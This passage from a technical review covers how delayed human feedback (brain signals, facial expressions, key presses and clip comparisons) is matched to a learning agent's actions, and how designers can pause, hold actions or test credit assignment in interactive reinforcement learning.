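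The wave is hard to see among the brain's other activity, so researchers train a program, called a decoder, to recognize it. The usual system cuts out a window of EEG after each event the software knows about, such as a robot's move, and the decoder estimates whether the window contains an error response. The designer decides in advance that each estimate applies to the event before its window, so the system needs no delay distribution to assign credit.

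A brain signal can be matched to the action that caused it if events are far enough apart. In *Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials* (Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and Müller-Putz, 2019), 15 people steered a robot arm toward a target by moving their own hand. In 30% of trials the arm suddenly stopped and rose by 5 cm. The brain response peaked about 0.25, 0.35 and 0.57 seconds after the arm began to rise, and it differed from normal activity until 0.78 seconds. The filter that cleaned the signal in real time caused part of the delay in the last peak, and a builder has to account for this.

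Their decoder used the EEG from 0.30 to 0.75 seconds after the error. If an agent acted every half second, the windows for consecutive actions would not overlap. On a robot like the TurtleBot, with steps of 33 ms, each window would last almost 14 steps. The windows for two neighboring steps would share 93% of their data, so the decoder would give both steps nearly the same score even if one was good and the other bad.

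As with key presses, the timing has to be measured from when the person saw the event. The arm began to rise 0.21 seconds after the software marked the error, and Lopes-Dias and colleagues corrected for this delay. Without the correction, the window would have ended 0.54 seconds after the visible error and missed the last peak.

### When nobody knows the moment of the mistake

A robot in continuous motion can go wrong at any time, so there may be no known event at which to start an EEG window. *Asynchronous detection of error potentials* describes a decoder that instead constantly checks a sliding window of recent EEG.

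Lopes-Dias and colleagues tested this live. Their decoder checked a new window every 18 ms and reported an error when two windows in a row passed a threshold. It detected the error in 70% of the trials with an error, mostly within a second, and raised no false alarm in 86.8% of the correct trials. But a correct trial lasted only about two seconds, so the decoder would raise about four false alarms per minute at that rate. If a robot made six mistakes a minute, the decoder would detect about four of them, and about half of its reports would be wrong.

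A decoder that slides over a continuous brain signal detects an error some time after it happens, just as a person presses a feedback key late. The builder can therefore measure the decoder's delay by planting errors at known times, then use that delay to divide the credit among recent actions, as TAMER does.

Gradual mistakes, such as an arm slowly drifting off course, are harder to detect from brain signals because people notice them at different moments. The positive peak and the last negative peak are only about 0.2 seconds apart, so if the times at which people notice differ by that much, one person's positive peak can coincide with another's negative peak. Averages timed from the start of a gradual error show no clear wave.

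A decoder trained on sudden errors can still detect gradual ones and estimate when they began. But as with continuous ratings, the response comes only once the person notices the error, which may be long after it began.

### Training a robot arm with recorded EEG

In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a can and carry it past four obstacles. They used EEG recordings from *A Feasibility Study for Validating Robot Actions Using EEG-Based Error-Related Potentials* (Ehrlich and Cheng, 2018), in which 12 people watched a real robot make mistakes. For each person, they trained a decoder on the other 11 people's recordings. The decoders' accuracy was mostly between 70% and 90%.

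At each step, the arm received a reward that was larger when the decoder estimated a lower probability of an error. It also received the task's own reward for success and penalties for collisions. In the last third of training, it succeeded in 39% of test episodes. An arm without the EEG reward never succeeded, and one with a detailed hand-designed reward succeeded 54% of the time.

Kim and colleagues cut the EEG into two-second windows aligned to "feedback onset", which a follow-up paper describes as the moment the person saw the outcome of the robot's action. During training, a buffer passed these windows to the decoder as if they were arriving live. But the 12 people never saw the simulated arm, and the researchers do not explain how they matched a recorded window to a simulated action. Kim's longer account in a master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for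 Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025), gives the same description.

The results are hard to interpret without knowing how the recorded windows were matched to the arm's actions. If the windows were played in their original order, the feedback was unrelated to what the arm did. If a program chose an error recording whenever the arm made a mistake, the program already had the correct label for each action, so credit was assigned correctly from the start. The improvement would then show that a robot can learn from a decoder that is often wrong. Neither setup tests whether a live system would credit a reaction to the right action.

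Live training would also take much longer. The arm trained for 150,000 steps, and recording a separate two-second window for each would take 83 hours.

The follow-up, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025), used the same recordings for a similar task. The success rate was 22% without EEG, 37% when the decoded feedback had a weight of 0.3, and 14% when the weight was 0.5. The researchers suggest that the higher weight amplified the decoder's errors and made the arm too cautious. But in the first study, the highest weight tested (0.7) worked best, so a builder can't just copy the weight from either study.

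### Blood-oxygen signals

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines infrared light through the forehead to measure changes in blood flow and oxygen in the front of the brain. It tolerates movement better than EEG but is much slower. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025), Santaniello, Russell and colleagues give its latency as 5 to 7 seconds. They recorded 25 people watching or controlling a simulated robot arm, a lunar lander and the game Flappy Bird.

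To handle the delay, the researchers divided the recording into overlapping windows of about 5 to 7 seconds and labeled each one with the agent's performance at the end of the window. This doesn't match the brain signal to the behavior that caused it, because the response to the last action in a window peaks after the window ends. With a latency of six seconds, a six-second window mostly reflects what happened 6 to 12 seconds before the action that supplies its label.

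The method can still work when performance changes slowly. In the tasks that people only watched, an agent that started to go wrong stayed wrong until the end of the episode, so the label was often the same as several seconds earlier.

Their decoders distinguished good from poor performance with an average F1 score of 0.67. F1 combines misses and false alarms into one number, and guessing would score 0.50. For people whose data the decoders were not trained on, the scores were between 0.44 and 0.54, close to guessing. Training on a fifth of the new person's data raised them to between 0.52 and 0.57. Even the 0.67 may be too high, because neighboring windows share most of their data and the researchers don't say whether they kept overlapping windows from being split between the training and test sets.

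In *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) used recordings of 21 people to help train a simulated robot to pick up and place a cube. They write that their four-second windows "avoid the credit assignment problem", but leave correcting for the blood-flow delay to future work. A four-second window is shorter than that delay, so it can't include both an action and the peak of the response to it.

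The robot still learned faster when the brain signal was used to adjust the estimated value of each recorded action than when it learned from the same recordings without the signal. Using the signal to adjust the reward made little or no difference. Adding more random errors to the decoder's output reduced the benefit, which suggests that the benefit came from the decoded signal. A new user would probably benefit less, because these decoders were trained on data from all the available participants and such decoders transfer poorly to other people.

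### Facial expressions

For *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), Cui, Zhang and colleagues filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi drive around a grid. The taxi earned $6 for picking up a passenger and lost $1 for hitting a roadblock or $5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's earnings, but the researchers did not ask them to teach it or react to it.

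Two of the researchers marked when each expression or head movement began, without seeing what the taxi was doing. Reactions were likely to begin between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it. Frowns were associated with losses and nods with gains, and both most often began about 1.5 seconds after the event. Smiles were common but didn't reliably indicate a gain or a loss.

The team then trained a neural network to identify the type of event from the viewer's face and head movements. They tried time windows of different lengths within the range from the timing analysis. The best window started at the event and included the next 12 short blocks of video, so the network could use a reaction that began before the event only if it was still visible once the event happened.

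The network ranked the three kinds of event by value better than chance on recordings it had not trained on. In a live test with 10 new viewers, nine of the taxis earned more than a taxi that moved at random. This test was informal, with unpaid friends watching at home during the COVID-19 pandemic.

The window worked partly because uneventful steps usually separated the taxi's gains and losses. When Cui and colleagues tried to predict how good each step was, the network learned nothing that carried over to new data. They suspected *time-aliasing*, in which two neighboring steps have nearly identical video but different labels. Fast agents cause the same problem for EEG windows.

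The window was also too short for a second task, in which a robot arm sorted cans for recycling. The arm received a command every 25 ms, but people seemed to react to whole movements, such as picking up the wrong object. The researchers therefore averaged the network's scores over each movement and across all viewers. The resulting ranking of eight movements agreed fairly well with the true ranking (a rank correlation of 0.70). This method assigns credit to a whole movement and does not identify the command that made it go wrong.

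Other studies show how much the timing of reactions depends on the situation. In *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (2022), people's faces reacted an average of 0.02 seconds before the error began (standard deviation 2.21 seconds), and the reactions lasted about 10 seconds. A robot that acts every second would take about 10 more actions during that time, so a system should use the start of an expression to assign credit, not every frame that contains it.

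*Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) found that people outside the laboratory reacted to nearly 98% of a robot's errors, but took 18.8 seconds on average (standard deviation 36.6 seconds). Some reactions must have taken well over a minute. People also reacted to the later consequences of an error, so a late reaction may not be about the original mistake.

Arakawa and colleagues also tried DQN-TAMER on a small robot car in a physical maze. A camera filmed a person's face, and a neural network sorted the expressions into eight categories. A happy face counted as +1, while anger, contempt, disgust, fear and sadness counted as −1. The network got the sign wrong about 15% of the time, but the car still learned to get through the maze.

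If such errors are random, a good action gets an average label of 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7 instead of 1, and a bad one gets −0.7. The agent needs more feedback, but the errors don't move praise from one action to another as a delay does. Arakawa and colleagues showed the car's learning in a video but published no scores or reaction times for it. DQN-TAMER also learns from the task's own reward, so we can't tell how much the faces contributed. Treating every happy face as praise is also risky, given what Cui and colleagues found about smiles.

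### Comparing the signals

The table compares the timing of these reactions.

| Signal | Typical latency | Spread | What marks the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-related potential (EEG) | Peaks at about 0.1 to 0.6 s | Live detections mostly within 1 s of a sudden error | A known robot action, or a detection in a sliding window |
| Blood oxygen (fNIRS) | 5 to 7 s | Not measured separately; windows last 4 to 7 s | The agent's performance at the end of the window |
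| Face and head, paid viewers of a taxi game | About 1.5 s for frowns and nods | From 2.8 s before to 3.6 s after | A gain or loss in the game |
| Face, viewers of robot errors | About 0 s | Standard deviation of 2.2 s | The start of the error, as coded by researchers |
| Reactions outside the laboratory | 18.8 s | Standard deviation of 36.6 s | The robot's error |

In Mountain Car, with steps of 150 ms, the 0.45-second EEG window would cover three steps, while the time range of facial reactions in the taxi game would cover about 43. Even a perfect reading of the face could not identify which of those actions prompted the reaction, although it could still be used to evaluate a whole swing of the car.

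Santaniello and colleagues propose using EEG and fNIRS together. EEG could indicate when the person noticed a mistake, and the slower fNIRS signal could help rule out false alarms. Their experiments used only fNIRS, so they don't show whether the combination would improve credit assignment.

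## Removing the delay by changing the interaction

The methods described so far take a late signal and estimate which action it was about. Another approach is to change the training so that each signal could plausibly refer to only one action. The agent can stop and wait for a judgment, slow down, or continue the same action until the trainer has had time to react. The trainer can also judge a recording after the agent has finished. Each option has a drawback, such as taking more of the trainer's time, giving up fine control of the agent, or losing the chance to correct it immediately.

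### Pausing after every step

Arzate Cruz and Igarashi list ways to deal with delay, including pausing after every step, as the virtual dog did. Pausing doesn't require a delay distribution, and it suits trainers who know the task less well and need longer to decide.

If an agent pauses for a rating after every step, the time spent rating grows with the number of steps. The TurtleBot takes about 1,800 steps a minute, so at one second per judgment, a minute of driving would take half an hour to rate. The ratings would also mean little, because a robot hardly moves in 33 ms. A fast agent should pause only at decisions a person can recognize, such as which way to go around an obstacle. Even then, long sessions are risky because people tend to give less feedback as they tire.

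Pausing works best in a simulation, where a car frozen in the middle of a swing resumes at the same speed. A real car has to brake to pause, so the trainer may judge the braking instead of the action before it.

A pause also gives the trainer time to reward an action she expects, as people did in the kitchen experiment. A separate control for suggesting the next action would keep many of these early rewards out of the feedback.

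### Slowing down where the agent is unsure

Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues (2016), in *A Need for Speed*, tested an agent that slowed down only when it didn't know what to do. The agent was a virtual dog in a simulated house. It received commands such as "move the blue chair to the purple room" and had to work out from rewards and punishments what they meant. From the feedback so far, it calculated the probability that each possible move was the best one. The entropy of these probabilities measured its uncertainty:

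H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

H is 0 when the dog is certain and about 1.39 when four moves are equally likely. The time between moves, in seconds, then followed an S-shaped curve:

T = 0.5 + 1.5 ÷ (1 + e^(−10(H − 0.5)))

A dog that gives one move a 90% probability and another 10% has an entropy of 0.33 and waits 0.72 seconds. If it gives two moves equal probability, it waits 1.81 seconds. The published formula uses one variable for both the shortest wait (0.5 seconds) and the entropy at the middle of the curve (also 0.5). Anyone who changes the speed should use two separate variables, or the dog's threshold for being unsure will change too.

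Peng and colleagues based the range of 0.5 to 2 seconds per move on Hockley's reaction times and a pilot study with 60 people. In the pilot, slower dogs received more feedback and needed fewer moves to learn, but took longer overall. The main study had another 60 people, recruited online. Each trained two dogs in three houses, under two of four conditions: always fast (0.5 seconds), always slow (2 seconds), adaptive, or adaptive with an explanation that the speed reflected the dog's confidence.

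The adaptive dog learned in significantly less time than the slow dog, with a similar number of moves. It needed significantly fewer moves than the fast dog and didn't take significantly longer. The share of tasks that people taught successfully did not differ significantly among the three dogs. The adaptive dog avoided the main drawback of each of the others, which is a more accurate description than Peng and colleagues' claim that it "dominates" them.

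People also gave feedback more often when the adaptive dog was moving slowly, which is when it most needed the information. Explaining the changes in speed led to more feedback but otherwise similar results. Still, of the 87% of people who had a preference, 73% preferred a constant speed because they found that dog easier to predict or control.

The study did not measure whether feedback reached the right move, and half a second is probably too short for that. The invented trainer in the calibration example has an average delay of 0.66 seconds, including system latency. If she judged each move as it began, only 23% of her signals would arrive within 0.5 seconds, compared with 92% within one second and over 99% within two. An agent that is confident but wrong also keeps moving fast, so the punishment for its mistake tends to arrive during the next move. A minimum of one second per move would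 prevent most of these errors.

### Holding an action

An agent that can't stop may be able to hold each action for longer, as the robot Nexi did. Holding an action for 1.5 seconds would outlast about 99% of the invented trainer's delays. TAMER's credit calculation can handle the presses that come soon after the action changes.

Holding each action makes the agent react more slowly. A robot driving at half a meter per second covers 75 cm during a 1.5-second hold, perhaps with an obstacle in the way. The builder can reduce this problem by making the robot hold a behavior instead of a motor command. While it holds "follow the ball", a controller can still steer 30 times a second. But the trainer can teach the robot only when to follow the ball, not how to steer.

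The theory of *bandits* explains why holding an action helps even when nobody knows the delay of any particular signal. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of K choices. Each choice gives a random reward with a fixed average, and the learner tries to collect as much reward as possible. *Regret* is the total reward it loses on average by not always making the best choice. If the best choice averages 0.6, a learner that makes a choice averaging 0.5 for 1,000 steps adds 100 to its regret.

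Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback*, studied a version in which each reward arrives after a random delay. The learner sees only the total that arrives at each step and never finds out which choices produced it. Their examples include an advertiser who can't tell which advertisement led to a sale, and a trainer's key presses pose the same problem.

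Their solution is to make the same choice many times in a row. Suppose the learner does this for n steps. Some rewards from earlier choices arrive during this block, and some of the block's own rewards arrive after it ends. If the mean delay is D steps, each of these groups contains at most D rewards on average, however long the block is. With rewards between 0 and 1, the expected error in the block's average reward is therefore at most

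D ÷ n

For the invented trainer and the TurtleBot, D is about 20 steps. A block of 20 steps could have an error of 1, which makes it useless, while a block of 200 steps (6.6 seconds) has an error of at most 0.1. This bound is the rule of thumb for naive matching without the factor of 2, which came from signals running from −1 to +1.

The algorithm works in rounds:

1. It makes each remaining choice in turn for a long block.
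2. It averages the rewards that arrived during each choice's blocks so far.
3. It drops every choice whose average is below the best one by more than a set tolerance, which starts at 0.5.
4. It halves the tolerance and starts a new round with longer blocks.

One version adds an extra block between rounds and ignores the rewards that arrive during it, so that late rewards from a dropped choice don't affect the next round.

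Pike-Burke and colleagues proved that if the learner knows the mean delay and an upper limit on the delay, and that limit is not too large, its regret after T steps is at most a constant times

√(KT log K) + KD

The first term is roughly what a learner would face without delay. The second is added by the delay and doesn't grow with T. If the learner is given only the mean delay, the second term is multiplied by log T. Earlier methods that use information about which choice produced each reward also have a delay term of order KD, so lacking that information makes surprisingly little difference in the long run.

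The long run can take hundreds of thousands of steps, though. In one simulation, the learner had two choices with rewards of 0.5 and 0.6, and the mean delay was 50 steps. When the delays were exponentially distributed, one version of the algorithm had only just dropped the worse choice after 250,000 steps. A robot that acts 30 times a second would need more than two hours to take that many steps.

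*Adaptive Algorithms for Multi-armed Bandit with Composite and Anonymous Feedback* (Wang, Wang and Huang, 2020) later removed the need to know anything about the delay. Its learner uses increasingly long blocks, for example k² steps for the k-th block of each choice. Each block adds about the same amount of misplaced reward, so the error per step shrinks as the blocks grow. The regret grows only with log T, which is the best possible order, and the method always outperformed the earlier one in simulations.

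Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues (2021), in *Nonstochastic Bandits with Composite Anonymous Feedback*, considered the worst case, in which an adversary sets the rewards and spreads each one over up to d steps after the choice. Their learner holds each choice for at least 2d + 1 steps and uses only the feedback from the last d + 1, which can only come from that choice. In this setting, the missing labels do increase regret. With K choices and T steps, it is of order √((d+1)KT), compared with √((d+K)T) when the learner knows where each reward came from. For five choices and d = 20, that is about twice as much, ignoring constants. They also proved that no method can do much better.

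A builder should not copy the rule of ignoring the first half of each hold, because a human trainer, unlike a bandit, may not give feedback at every step. She may press a key only once, when she first sees what the agent is doing. With d set to the invented trainer's longest delay, 1.24 seconds, the rule would discard almost all of her feedback.

### Where a trainer differs from a bandit

The biggest difference is that in a bandit problem, the agent's choices don't change its situation. A robot that turns left for six seconds ends up facing another way, where turning left may no longer be right. The theory therefore supports holding an action for long enough to judge it, but its regret bounds don't apply to a robot learning a whole task.

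Trainers also change how often they respond and, like the virtual dog's trainers, what standards they apply. Thomaz and colleagues found that the number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, as people realized that their feedback was helping. This can mislead a learner that averages over steps and counts silence as zero. If a trainer likes two actions equally but praises 60% of steps early on and 90% later, the action tested later looks 50% better. Alternating between the actions, or averaging over signals instead of steps, reduces this error.

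The same study found that about 70% of rewards were positive. This bias does less harm, because a general tendency to praise raises the average for every action. But people also gave rewards before the action, and the theory doesn't allow for negative delays. It also assumes that delays don't depend on the rewards, but people notice a crash sooner than a gradual drift.

### Judging a recording

*Stochastic Submodular Bandits with Delayed Composite Anonymous Bandit Feedback* (2023) points out that a learner needs to repeat its choices only when the feedback doesn't identify the action it refers to, because otherwise the learner will eventually know the reward for each action. A trainer can identify the action by marking the relevant moment in a recording.

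The delay comes back if the trainer presses a key while the video plays at normal speed. At quarter speed, a delay of 0.66 seconds covers five of the TurtleBot's steps instead of 20. Stopping the video and moving through it frame by frame removes the delay completely. At quarter speed, reviewing the video takes the trainer at least four minutes per minute of behavior, and the agent can't learn from the feedback until she has finished.

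In a simulation, the trainer can rewind the agent as well as the video. *Let's Do the Time Warp Again* (Burn, Crabbe and Hwa, 2021) presents a system built to do this for the video game Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. When the trainer saw a mistake, she could freeze the game, rewind it by up to 50 states, and play from there herself. The agent learned from her actions.

In the study, 49 students each taught an agent for at most 10 minutes. After further training alone, these agents averaged a reward of 41, compared with 26 for agents without a teacher and 42 to 45 for agents taught by programs that had already learned the game. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewinding, because no group of students taught without it. Some delay also remained, because the game ran at normal speed once it restarted. Whenever a student was slow to press a key, the agent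 recorded "do nothing" as the recommended action.

Another option is to show people single moments instead of a video. In *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025), Sun, Zhu and Howard had people teach a robot arm by rating still pictures. Each picture showed the arm's position as a dot and its next movement as an arrow, and people set the reward with a slider. The robot needed eight ratings to learn a skill, because its model of the task had eight unknown numbers.

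Reaction time played no part, but people still had trouble choosing the right rewards. The ideal reward penalized large movements, so in one example a movement that reached the target deserved the lowest score. Half of the 20 participants could see the ideal rewards while they practiced. This guidance improved the robot's learning by 89% on the skill they practiced and by 70% on a new one.

### Comparing clips and whole answers

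In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare two clips of an agent's behavior, each lasting one to two seconds. People could prefer one clip, call them equal, or say they couldn't compare them. The system used the answers to train a reward model, which then scored every step the agent took.

This approach suits agents that need far more experience than anyone could watch. People saw less than 1% of the agent's behavior. They took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison and 30 minutes to 5 hours per task. About an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. A slow answer does no harm, because it stays attached to its pair of clips. *Pref-GUIDE*'s comparisons lack this advantage, because they come from ratings that people gave live.

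An answer still doesn't identify which part of a clip was better. The reward model adds up the scores of each clip's steps and compares the totals, much as LfDI does with costs. Suppose that in clip A a robot makes a good turn and then bumps into a table, while in clip B it makes a bad turn but stops in time. The table below lists two sets of scores for these clips.

| | Good turn | Bump | Total for A | Bad turn | Stop | Total for B |
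|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the person thinks | +1 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| What the model might learn | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Both sets predict a 73% probability that the person will prefer B, but a robot trained on the second would avoid good turns and ignore bumps. Other clips can resolve the ambiguity if they combine the same actions differently, as with aggregate fitting. Shorter clips leave less ambiguity but give the person less information to judge by. Christiano and colleagues found that comparing clips was nearly as fast as comparing single states and significantly more helpful.

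People who rate chatbots face the same ambiguity on a larger scale. A chatbot writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a single judgment of the whole answer covers hundreds of actions. The rater can spend ten minutes checking facts without changing which actions get credit. But if an answer with nine correct sentences and one false one loses a comparison, the result doesn't show that the false sentence was the reason. The rater could mark that sentence, which takes longer, or compare two answers that differ only in that sentence.

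In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) note that comparisons don't determine a unique reward for each step. They collected 350 comparisons of simulated off-road drives by a robot. Both drives in a pair had the same start, goal and obstacles, so any difference came from the robot's behavior. People also chose reasons for their preference, such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness", and the reward model learned to predict both the preferences and the reasons.

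Adding the learned reward to the task's own reward raised the robot's success rate from 67.5% to 77.5%, but this gain reflects all the human feedback, not just the reasons. Each reason also applies to an entire clip, so the model learns what to look for but not when it happened. To choose among the possible rewards, Nayak and colleagues penalize large values and sudden changes from one step to the next. Penalizing sudden changes makes sense for a smooth drive, but it spreads the blame for a brief mistake over neighboring steps, much as individual fitting does.

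### Choosing a method

The next table gives the estimated time needed to rate one minute of the TurtleBot's behavior. The estimates assume one second per judgment during pauses, 2-second waits at one step in 20, and 4 seconds per comparison of two 1.5-second clips.

| Method | Judgments | Trainer's time | What each judgment covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause after every step | 1,800 | 31 minutes | 33 ms of behavior |
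| Slow down where unsure | About 90 | 4 minutes | One uncertain step |
| Hold each action for 1.5 s | 40 | 1 minute | One held action |
| Mark a recording at quarter speed | One per mistake | At least 4 minutes | A chosen moment |
| Compare clips | 20 | 80 seconds | Which of two clips is better |

Holding is the simplest of these, but it is unsuitable when the agent has to react during the hold. A helicopter, for example, can't freeze or safely repeat a command for 1.5 seconds, so its trainer has to judge recordings or give live feedback and use a calculation to assign credit to the right actions. The guide below combines these considerations.

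| Agent's time step | Can it safely pause or hold? | Trainer's time | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s or longer | Either | Any | Keep the speed, and split credit only for signals just after a change |
| 0.5 to 2 s | It can pause | Plentiful | Pause after every step |
| 0.5 to 2 s | It can wait between steps | Limited | Slow down where unsure, with at least 1 s per step |
| Under 0.5 s | It can pause | Plentiful | Pause at recognizable decisions, or rewind if it is a simulation |
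| Under 0.5 s | It can hold but not pause | Limited | Hold each behavior for about 1.5 s |
| Under 0.5 s | Neither | Plentiful | Mark recordings frame by frame |
| Under 0.5 s | Neither | Limited | Compare clips, or use live feedback with a credit calculation |

If the agent needs thousands of hours of experience, clip comparisons are the practical choice at any speed, because nobody could watch all of it. Judging recordings can't stop a mistake as it happens, so a robot that could hurt someone also needs a person or a program that can stop it.

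## Testing whether credit reaches the right action

Most experiments with delayed feedback measure only how well the agent does its task. Arakawa and colleagues simulated a trainer whose delays the agent didn't know, but they reported the agents' rewards, not how much credit reached the target actions. Zhu and colleagues measured rewards and crashes. However, an agent may do well with misplaced credit because neighboring steps are often alike, or do badly with perfect credit because something else is wrong. A builder therefore has to measure credit separately, beginning in a simulation where it is known which action each piece of feedback refers to.

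### A simulated trainer with known targets

The builder writes a program that judges actions by a fixed rule, picks a random delay for each signal and records which action the signal was about. The agent receives only the signal and its arrival time. Afterwards, the builder checks how much credit went to the action each signal was about.

In the invented log below, a robot takes five steps of 0.2 seconds each. The program reacts 0.45 seconds after a moment in step 2 and 0.30 seconds after a moment in step 4.

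| Step | Time | True judgment | Signal that arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.2 s | Good | – |
| 2 | 0.2 to 0.4 s | Bad | – |
| 3 | 0.4 to 0.6 s | Good | – |
| 4 | 0.6 to 0.8 s | Good | "Bad" at 0.70 s, about step 2 |
| 5 | 0.8 to 1.0 s | Bad | "Good" at 0.95 s, about step 4 |

Naive matching credits the signals to steps 4 and 5. A fixed shift of 0.4 seconds moves them back to 0.30 and 0.55 seconds, which fall in steps 2 and 3. TAMER uses a uniform density of 2.5 per second over delays from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. For the "bad" signal, step 2 covers delays of 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, so it gets 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 of the credit. The same calculation gives the other shares.

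| Method | Credit for "bad" | Credit for "good" | Share on target | Share on steps that deserve the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive matching | Step 4: 1 | Step 5: 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed shift of 0.4 s | Step 2: 1 | Step 3: 1 | 50% | 100% |
| Uniform density | Step 1: 0.25, step 2: 0.5, step 3: 0.25 | Step 2: 0.125, step 3: 0.5, step 4: 0.375 | 44% | 69% |

The last column includes credit that goes to the wrong step when that step has the same true judgment as the intended one. For example, the fixed shift gives step 3 the praise meant for step 4, which does little harm because both steps were good.

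The fixed shift puts more credit on the right action than the density does, and this would often happen in a longer log too. For example, if delays of 0, 1 and 2 steps have probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, a one-step shift puts 60% of the credit on the right action, and the correct probabilities put 0.3² + 0.6² + 0.1² = 46% there. But in the maze where good and bad moves alternate, aggregate fitting with the correct probabilities gives the good move its true value of 1, while the shift gives it 0.2.

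A builder who maximizes only the share on target will therefore put all the credit on the most likely step. The average logarithm of the target's credit is a better score for comparing delay distributions, because the true probabilities get the highest score in the long run. In this example, the true probabilities score −0.90 and equal probabilities score −1.10. The one-step shift scores minus infinity because it sometimes gives the target no credit.

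The builder should also check whether the trained feedback model ranks actions in the same order as the program's rule. Adding a run in which the agent is told the true target of every signal makes task success easier to interpret. If the agent still fails in that run, better credit assignment will not fix the failure.

Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users*, list delay among the human characteristics that a simulated trainer can imitate. They tested two others in Mountain Car: accuracy and availability (how often the trainer can respond). Varying each from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points gave them 36 simulated trainers, and they ran each one 100 times. Learning got worse quickly as accuracy fell.

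Delay needs to be tested separately from accuracy, because late feedback does most of its harm just after a change in behavior. A builder can do this by copying the design and using delay as one of the two characteristics. Bignold and colleagues also recommend that simulated trainers sometimes behave unusually, as people do, which for delay means including a few very slow presses.

Testing with one simulated trainer is not enough, because the result can depend heavily on how that person is simulated. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) tested the same AI assistant in a cooking simulation while changing the language model that played its user. The assistant's rate of finishing on time ranged from 2.2% to 28.9%, though that test didn't involve delayed feedback.

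Results also depend on the task. According to Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, adding human feedback to the reward works well in grid worlds with all kinds of users, but it was ineffective in the game Infinite Mario, even with experts.

### Varying the assumed delay

Next, the builder changes the delay the agent assumes but keeps the simulated trainer the same. The table shows this for a fixed shift, with the same delay probabilities as before. The last three columns give the average label for a good action, which should be 1.

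| Assumed shift | Share on target | Strictly alternating | Runs of 2 steps | Runs of 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 30% | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| 1 step | 60% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 2 steps | 10% | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.76 |
| 3 steps | 0% | 0.20 | −0.60 | 0.56 |

A shift of three steps never credits the target action. It still gives good actions a positive label when good and bad actions come in runs of 10, and it does as well as the best shift when they alternate. An agent could therefore succeed in either task without the target action ever receiving credit, then fail when its good and bad actions start to follow a different pattern.

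In a related example, *CARE* (2026), a study of robots that carry objects under a person's guidance, delayed the operator's response to the robot by 0, 0.5, 1 or 2 seconds without changing the robot's software. Final success changed less than the share of trips on which the robot stalled or lost track of the operator. Recording only final success would therefore have underestimated the effect of the delay.

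The width of the peak shows how accurately the builder has to measure a real trainer's delay. If the results are the same at every setting, either the task is insensitive to timing or the program is ignoring the setting. Assuming an absurdly long delay, such as a minute, will usually show which, because learning should fail if the program is using the setting. The builder should also vary the spread of the assumed delays separately from their average.

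### A window comparison with human feedback

*Feedback Manipulation Regularization* reports a small test of this kind, comparing three credit windows using a real person's feedback. An agent had to reach a goal in a simulated room by following the right-hand wall and then the bottom wall. It learned from 10 good demonstrations, 50 imperfect ones, and the person's key presses during replays of the imperfect ones. The researchers trained five agents with each window.

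| Window | Success rate | Standard deviation | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 ms | 0.688 | 0.46 | 0.124 |
| 600 ms | 0.708 | 0.45 | 0.097 |
| 1,000 ms | 0.758 | 0.43 | 0.119 |

*Misalignment* is the share of steps on which the agent entered areas it was supposed to avoid.

These results do not establish a best window, but the large standard deviations are not the reason. They only reflect the scoring of each episode as 1 or 0. With a success rate of p, such scores have a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), which for p = 0.708 is 0.45, the published value. This value would be the same whether the five agents performed identically or very differently.

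Each success rate comes from 2,500 test episodes, but only five agents produced them, each tested repeatedly near the end of its training. The uncertainty in the results therefore depends mainly on how much the agents differ. If success rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across trained agents, the gap of seven points between the shortest and longest windows is only 1.1 times its standard error, whereas it would be more than five times if all the episodes were independent. With that much variation between agents, the researchers would need about 17 agents per window for the gap to reach twice its standard error.

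Another experiment in the paper suggests that chance has a large effect. The researchers varied β, which controls how strongly feedback changes the policy. Misalignment was 0.097 at β = 10, 0.191 at 100 and 0.098 at 1,000. There is no obvious reason for misalignment to be about twice as high at the middle value, and the jump is more than three times the largest difference between windows.

The best window also differs between the two measures, since misalignment was lowest at 600 ms. A 1,000 ms window labels over three times as many steps per key press as a 300 ms window, so any benefit could come from the additional labeled steps. Moving a window of constant length, for example from 0–300 ms before the press to 300–600 ms, would test the effect of timing alone.

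The paper's other tasks don't settle the question. The agents that learned a different path through the same room used only the 600 ms window. In three tasks with simulated bodies that hop, swim or walk, a program gave the feedback, so there was no human delay to correct for.

### Planting mistakes with a real trainer

A builder usually can't know which step a real trainer is judging. Planted mistakes solve this problem, as they do in calibration, but here they test the whole system rather than measure the delay. They should be new mistakes, because a system will tend to do well on the ones the builder used to set its delay. The test has five steps:

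1. Keep the agent's policy fixed and save a copy of its feedback model.
2. At irregular times, make the agent do one plainly wrong thing that looks different from what comes before and after.
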